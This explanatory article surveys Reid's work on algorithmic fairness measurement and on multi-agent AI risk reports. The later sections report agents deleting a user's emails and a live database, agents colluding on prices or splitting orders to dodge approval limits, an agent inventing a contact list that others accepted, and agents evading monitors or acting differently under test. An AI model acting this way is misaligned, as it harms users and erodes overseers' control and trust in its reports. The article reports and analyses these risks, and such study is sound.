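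Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, then kept the ratio and changed only the classifier used to estimate it. Logistic regression and two close variants, ridge and lasso, gave very similar rankings. But on the independence criterion, the rankings from logistic regression and from a version with a polynomial kernel, which can fit curved patterns, had correlations of 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 on the three datasets. None of these differs significantly from zero, so one ranking was almost no use for predicting the other. Methods that estimate the ratio without a classifier often produced conflicting rankings too.

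Very confident predictions cause part of the problem. If the classifier's probability rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the odds rise from 999 to 9,999, so a few people with such high odds can dominate the average. For one model of the crime data, the classifier gave 112 communities a probability above 0.999, and the independence ratio was 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 reduced the ratio to 8.19, and capping them at 0.9 reduced it to 0.94, which looks almost perfectly fair. The January 2020 paper had warned that a single person could dominate the ratio.

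Almajed and colleagues also simulated 40 datasets in which they knew the true ratio. They started with two identical groups and moved them further apart in each new dataset. The rankings from logistic regression stayed close to the truth, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. The correlation for the polynomial version started at 0.95 but fell to −0.21 when the groups hardly overlapped. This suggests that a bad choice of classifier caused much of the disagreement. However, the simulated groups had bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, which logistic regression assumes but real data may not have. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 made the classifiers agree much more closely on the simulated data but gave mixed results on the real data, so extreme probabilities are not the whole explanation.

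Agreement between logistic regression, ridge and lasso is also weak evidence that they are right. All three are linear, so their predicted probability can only rise or fall steadily as the score increases. They would miss a group whose scores are more scattered but no higher on average. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan had detected that kind of unfairness in their simulations by using a non-linear form of logistic regression.

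The criticism applies less to normalised mutual information, which the later tests left out. This measure uses logarithms of probabilities instead of odds. When the classifier is right, raising its predicted probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 changes the logarithm by less than 0.001. The measure still depends on a good classifier, but a few very confident predictions should distort it much less. An auditor using either measure would benefit from trying several classifiers and checking their calibration on held-out data.

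### The Human Rights Commission's simulated electricity company

In November 2020 the Australian Human Rights Commission published *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2020), a technical paper on algorithmic bias for which Gradient Institute led the technical work. The paper simulates an electricity company that uses AI to predict which customers will be profitable and offers them a cheaper contract. Reid is one of seven authors listed alphabetically, so his position does not show how much of the work he did. Gradient Institute also built an interactive simulation for the Commission's website, according to the institute's project page, *Australian Human Rights Commission*.

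The company makes yes/no decisions, so the team could use simpler measures than those in the regression papers. Selection parity, which is independence for a yes/no decision, compares the share of each group that gets an offer. Equal opportunity, one part of separation, compares the share of each group's profitable customers who get an offer. Precision parity, one part of sufficiency, compares the share of each group's selected customers who turn out to be profitable.

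The team used invented data so that they could introduce one problem at a time and know the right answer. They simulated five cases.

| Source of the problem | Effect in the simulation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people have lower average incomes | An accurate model selects fewer of them | A lower threshold for the group evens out selection but admits more unprofitable customers |
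| Old records make women look less profitable than they now are | The model selects 13% fewer profitable women than profitable men | Retraining on current data almost removes the gap |
| Staff give south-east Asian Australians less help with late bills, so their payment records look worse | The model selects fewer of them | Change how staff behave, or correct for the bias in the records |
| People under 25 make up less than 1% of 10,000 records | Accuracy is 94% on the training data but 87% for young applicants | Adding 900 records of young people raises their accuracy to 90% |
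| The data leave out age and anything that would reveal it | The model wrongly rejects too many young people | Restoring age raises overall accuracy from 88% to 90% |

In the first case, the decisions repeat an existing disadvantage even though the data and the model are accurate, so correcting errors is not always enough. Lowering the threshold improves selection parity but worsens precision parity, so the company has to choose between these measures as well as between fairness and profit.

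Many companies try to prevent discrimination by deleting the protected attribute, and the simulation shows two ways this can fail. When the team deleted sex from the outdated records, the model started using browsing history, which predicted a customer's sex well. The gap between men and women shrank but did not disappear. In the last case, leaving out age created the unfairness, because income predicted profitability well for older customers but not for younger ones, and the model could not treat the two groups differently without data on age.

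Biased payment records are the hardest case to detect. Equal opportunity and precision parity differed by only 1 per cent between the groups, because the team calculated them from the same biased records that had skewed the model. The February 2020 penalties for separation and sufficiency would have the same weakness, since they also depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. Selection parity did show a gap, but a real difference between the groups could also produce one, so a company would have to investigate how its staff had created the records.

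Lattimore and colleagues defined algorithmic bias more broadly than unlawful discrimination. They warned that decisions like those in the simulation could breach Australian laws on race, sex or age discrimination, but each real case would need its own legal analysis. The effect sizes depend on the team's assumptions and do not show how common such problems are among real electricity companies.

### Guidance, training and audits

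Reid is more clearly credited on the second guide, *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (Reid, O'Callaghan and Lu, 2023), which sets out practices businesses can use to apply the federal government's eight AI principles. Gradient Institute produced the report with the National AI Centre, which CSIRO coordinated. It covers impact assessments, data curation, fairness measures, pilot studies and staff training, according to CSIRO's *New report to help business implement responsible AI* (2023). The release cites a survey in which 82 per cent of businesses believed they were using AI responsibly, but fewer than 24 per cent had measures in place to ensure it. Gradient Institute's *New guidance to help businesses implement responsible AI* gives a similar reason for the report, that high-level principles often do not directly help the people who build or oversee AI systems.

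Australian governments later used the report in their own guidance. The Department of Finance lists it, along with existing federal, state and territory practices, among the sources for a set of recommended practices for government AI. The listing suggests that officials read the report, but it does not show how much they took from it or whether it changed any particular system.

Besides his audits and staff training, Reid has developed AI governance frameworks and policy for government and for organisations in several countries, according to Gradient Institute. His profile lists no clients or audit results, so readers cannot judge how well this work succeeded or whether he used the 2020 fairness measures in it.

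## Assessing the risks of interacting AI agents

In 2025, Reid published the first of two reports on AI agents. He is first author of both, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded them. They cover LLM agents, which are large language models with software that lets them plan, use tools, observe the outcome and repeat. Agents form a multi-agent system if their actions or messages affect one another.

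*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that all belong to one organisation. For example, an HR agent that processes a new employee may need an IT agent to set up access and a finance agent to set up payroll. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to agents with different owners, including owners that an organisation cannot identify.

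### Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

The central claim of the 2025 report is that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Some failures appear only when agents exchange work, so testing each agent alone will miss them. Watson (2025), in *Australian report warns of emerging risks in multi-agent AI*, names Reid as lead author, and InnovationAus' *Multi-agent AI ratcheting up adoption and risk* also credits him with leading the study. Watson quotes Reid comparing agents to a team of people, which needs more than competent members, and saying that "reliable multi-agent AI systems need more than individually competent AI agents".

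An example that is not in either report illustrates part of the problem. Suppose five agents work in a chain, each gets its own step right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. All five steps will be right in 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, of cases, although a company that tested the agents separately would measure 95 per cent accuracy for each. The chain's accuracy would be higher if the agents tended to fail on the same cases, and lower if they handled one another's output less well than the test material.

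Reid and colleagues assume that the organisation controls how it sets up and deploys every agent, so they left hostile outsiders and competing companies for later work. They also focus on interactions between agents, although most real systems will include people. Common ownership removes some dangers but can create others. For example, if a government department standardises on one model because it is easier to test, any flaw in that model will affect every agent.

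### Six failure modes

A failure mode is a specific mechanism by which a system can fail, regardless of how likely or harmful the failure is. The 2025 report describes six and illustrates each with an invented workplace example.

A *cascading reliability failure* starts with one agent's mistake. Language models can do well at a hard task and badly at an easier one, and agents often accept each other's output without checking it. In the example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third reorganises the factory and books overtime, and a fourth hires trucks and warehouses. The last three agents do their jobs properly, but with a number ten times too large. As some experimental support for this pattern, Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a chain of planning, executing and reviewing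 agents. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

*Communication failures* can happen even when every message is true. After a power cut, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "fixed" and invites residents to resume normal use. Demand surges and the substation fails again. The 2026 report cites research by Cemri and colleagues in which miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems.

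*Monoculture collapse* occurs when agents share a weakness because they use the same or similar models. A bank might check transactions for fraud with five agents adapted from one base model. If that model misreads a phrase that fraudsters use, all five will approve the fraudulent transaction, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that it is legitimate.

Shared blind spots can make redundant checks much less useful. Suppose, in another illustration not taken from the reports, that three agents check the same work and each misses 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss an error only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of the time. If they have the same blind spots, all three could miss it up to 10 per cent of the time, in which case the second and third checkers would add nothing. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models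 by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. That figure does not measure how often two models are wrong together, so it cannot be used to estimate where a real system would fall between 0.1 and 10 per cent, but it is a good reason to be wary of agreement. Chierici (2026), an AI specialist at Gradient Institute who commented on drafts of the 2025 report, likewise argues that organisations should test agreement between agents before relying on it.

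*Conformity bias* also produces false agreement, but here the agents influence one another during the task. Developers train language models to be agreeable, which can lead them to defer to one another in a group. In the example, a consulting firm asks a panel of agents for a marketing plan. One agent pushes social media early on, the others go along with it, and the final plan leaves out trade shows and business partnerships, which would have suited the product better. Having the agents vote without seeing one another's answers would reduce conformity, but it would not correct a blind spot they already shared.

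An agent has a *deficient theory of mind* if it fails to work out what other agents know, want or will do. For example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300 per cent rise in demand for old games consoles. The inventory agent orders a huge number at the current price, while the pricing agent raises the price by 250 per cent. Neither considers what the other will do, and the consoles arrive just as the higher price drives customers away. As one test, the report suggests having each agent predict the others' next actions and comparing the predictions with what happens.

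In the first five cases, agents mostly fail because they lack some ability, but with *mixed motives* they can fail because they are good at pursuing their own targets. For example, one agent at a retailer tries to keep products in stock, while another tries to minimise the cash tied up in inventory. The cash agent delays orders, so the stock agent marks them all as critical. The cash agent then requires approval from the chief financial officer for orders over $10,000, and the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. Both agents can meet their targets while the company loses its bulk discounts.

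### Validity and staged testing

Reid and colleagues organise their advice on testing around validity, which is whether an assessment measures what it should and supports the conclusions people draw from it. They borrow five types of validity from research on educational testing and AI evaluation.

Content validity means a test covers the situations that matter, such as agents working under time pressure or with different information. Criterion validity means its results match a trusted standard or a real outcome. Construct validity means the test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Counting messages that express agreement, for instance, would be a poor measure of coordination because agents can agree on a mistake. External validity means the results hold in other settings. Greed in a simple bargaining game, for example, may be a poor guide to behaviour in a real negotiation. Consequential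 validity concerns the effects of using the results, including the harm if a company deploys a system because a test missed its worst flaw.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), a web page that introduces the report, wrongly attributes the six failure modes to "a lack of validity". In the report, validity is a property of the tests. A poor test may miss a blind spot that five agents share, but it does not cause the blind spot.

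No single test is valid in every respect, so the report recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Simulation is the main one, because agents' behaviour depends on the messages they have already exchanged. Analysts can also read the agents' logs, compare the system with a single agent or a human team, and deliberately try to make it fail (red teaming). Another language model can read the logs much faster than people can, but analysts need to check its judgements against people's. They should also be cautious about an agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decision.

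For the manufacturer, a team would first measure how accurately the forecasting agent reads charts and numbers in many styles. It would then enter the false figure of 105,000 into an isolated copy of the system and add up the resulting costs of materials, overtime and transport. Finally, it would time how long a human manager took to trace the problem to the original error.

The tests go through four stages, and each exposes the organisation to more possible harm. They start with simplified simulations, then move to sandboxed tests, which use realistic conditions but isolate the system from the real world. A small pilot with extra safeguards follows, and then full deployment with monitoring. If a new result conflicts with earlier ones, the team should find out why before moving on. A successful pilot can still mislead, because the extra human supervision may hide coordination problems that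 appear once it is removed.

The report also suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in real use. If 2 per cent of simulated runs fail and the factor is 3, the estimate is 6 per cent. The factor is meant to reflect how realistic the simulation is, but there is no formula for choosing it. If a failure never appears in the simulation, the estimate is zero whatever the factor. A failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in 500. This is partly why Reid and colleagues recommend red teaming for rare failures.

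### Three governance tiers

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the 2026 report on 10 August as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. Dustin Venini of Gradient Institute joined the four people who wrote the 2025 report.

Reid and colleagues revised their earlier list by separating failure modes from risk factors, which are conditions that make a failure more likely. Monoculture, conformity bias and mixed motives became risk factors. This is clearer because monoculture and conformity bias can both lead to the same failure, which the report calls false consensus. The report also adds controls, which are measures that prevent a failure, limit its damage, check that other safeguards work, or provide the records and identities those safeguards need.

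Its main idea is the governance tier, a class of deployment defined by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share. The tier determines who can act.

| Tier | Example | Who can act | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | A company chatbot passes travel requests to a booking agent | The organisation | Weak methods for testing whole systems; little sharing of data on failures |
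| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | Sellers' pricing agents compete in an online marketplace | Each organisation for its own agents; the participants through their agreement; whoever runs the shared infrastructure | Incompatible standards between suppliers; few places to test different companies' agents together |
| Open: no central authority | A purchasing agent deals with an unknown seller's agent | Each organisation for its own agents; voluntary groups that build public infrastructure | No widely trusted issuer of agent identities; no one able to halt a failure across platforms |

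In the singular example, an employee asks the chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent a sentence that omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. A structured handoff, in which the chatbot has to fill in a form, would leave those two fields empty and prompt the booking agent to ask. The organisation can make this change by itself, and according to the report it is one of the most effective measures available.

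An organisation can misjudge its tier. If a customer uses an AI agent to contact a company's service agent, the company no longer governs every agent in the system, even if its own software has not changed.

In the marketplace example, each seller tells its agent to maximise profit. The agents learn from one another's prices that rivals match price cuts but also tend to follow increases, so prices settle well above the competitive level. Nobody has told the agents to collude, and they exchange no messages. The report cites evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36 per cent after stations adopted pricing algorithms, though these were not language models. Sellers profit from the higher prices, so they have little reason to stop their own agents. The report therefore suggests relying on marketplace rules that require monitoring,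 and on the marketplace operator, which can see all sellers' prices and suspend trading.

In an open environment, an organisation can restrict its agent to a few safe actions, which makes the agent less useful. The organisation can also join others in adopting voluntary standards, which the report calls polycentric governance. The infrastructure for this is immature. For example, an agent might check a seller's reputation before buying, but one dishonest agent could register many identities and have them recommend one another. Researchers studying Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners. Tying each identity to a verified person or company would help, but no widely trusted body issues such identities.

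Human oversight gets harder at every tier. Agents can produce more decisions than people can review, and tired reviewers may approve them by reflex. The report suggests adding known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Agents' messages may also become difficult for people to read, and training agents to satisfy a monitor could encourage them to avoid detection. Keeping those messages readable remains an open problem.

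### Limits of the evidence

Both reports bring together other people's research and include no new experiments. The 2026 report also involved consultations with companies, including insurers, online marketplaces and suppliers of agents. It discloses the use of AI tools to search and summarise the literature and to edit the text, and says that its authors checked the final content.

In 2025, Reid and colleagues acknowledged that there was little data on real failures of agent systems, partly because companies worry about their reputations. By mid-2026 they had found through consultations that companies rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding software that starts several worker agents to do parts of a task. The 2026 report describes two public accidents as dramatic. In one an agent deleted a user's emails, and in the other an agent deleted a live database, but each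 involved only one agent.

Its best-documented group failure comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and files. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The case supports the warning about cascading errors but weakens one of the proposed remedies, because the error spread even though the group already used models from different companies.

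The 2025 report leaves out the severity of failures and how to treat them, on the grounds that both depend on the particular use and on how much risk an organisation will accept. This is reasonable for general guidance, but a company cannot use the report alone to decide which of the six failure modes to tackle first. The controls in the 2026 report fill part of this gap. The report does not prescribe any of them, for the same reason, so an organisation still has to judge the likely harm and the cost of prevention itself.

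The first report also focuses more on unreliable models than on deceptive ones, on the view that most risks to organisations in mid-2025 came from agents that were not capable enough. The 2026 report gives much more attention to deception, including agents that bargain dishonestly, collude or behave differently when they appear to be under test.

Neither report measures the benefits of using several agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites an internal Anthropic test in which a multi-agent research system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. Reid and colleagues accept that agents can correct one another by voting or averaging their answers, and recommend comparing any multi-agent system with a single agent. The comparison matters because a company that avoids multi-agent systems may end up with a less accurate single agent.

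### Related work and uptake

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, appeared in February 2025, five months before Reid's first report. It groups failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goals, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should not. Reid and colleagues cite it when discussing mixed motives. Their 2025 report covers a narrower range of systems but gives organisations more detail on how to test them. The 2026 report is closer in scope to Hammond's paper, and its most distinctive addition is its account of who can apply each control.

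Gradient Institute describes its work as a "world-first" report on risk methodology for multi-agent AI. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of the second report from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, applies the same term to the framework of risks, controls and actors. Both organisations have a stake in the reports. The summary is inconsistent about how new the dangers are, stating that none of the failure modes is entirely new but later referring to "entirely new types of failure". Reid and colleagues write that some failures closely resemble those of human organisations, while others are "genuinely new" because agents work at machine speed and one flaw can affect many identical copies.

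Most of the known uptake has been within government and the trade press. Solomon's *When AI agents interact* (2026) presented the 2026 report to Australian organisations on behalf of the National AI Centre on the day it came out. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* largely repeated the department's announcement. HCAMag's *New report warns of rising risks in multi-agent AI deployments* had covered the 2025 report for human resources managers. The reports reached people who might use them, but this coverage does not show whether any organisation changed how it tests or deploys agents.

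Others have independently raised similar concerns. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published three days after the second report, predicts that real-world interactions between agents will soon increase and points out that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Companies may also end up with multi-agent systems they never planned. An explainer listed on Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* describes agents inside leading AI laboratories that were each meant to work alone but found one another and began working together without explicit instructions.
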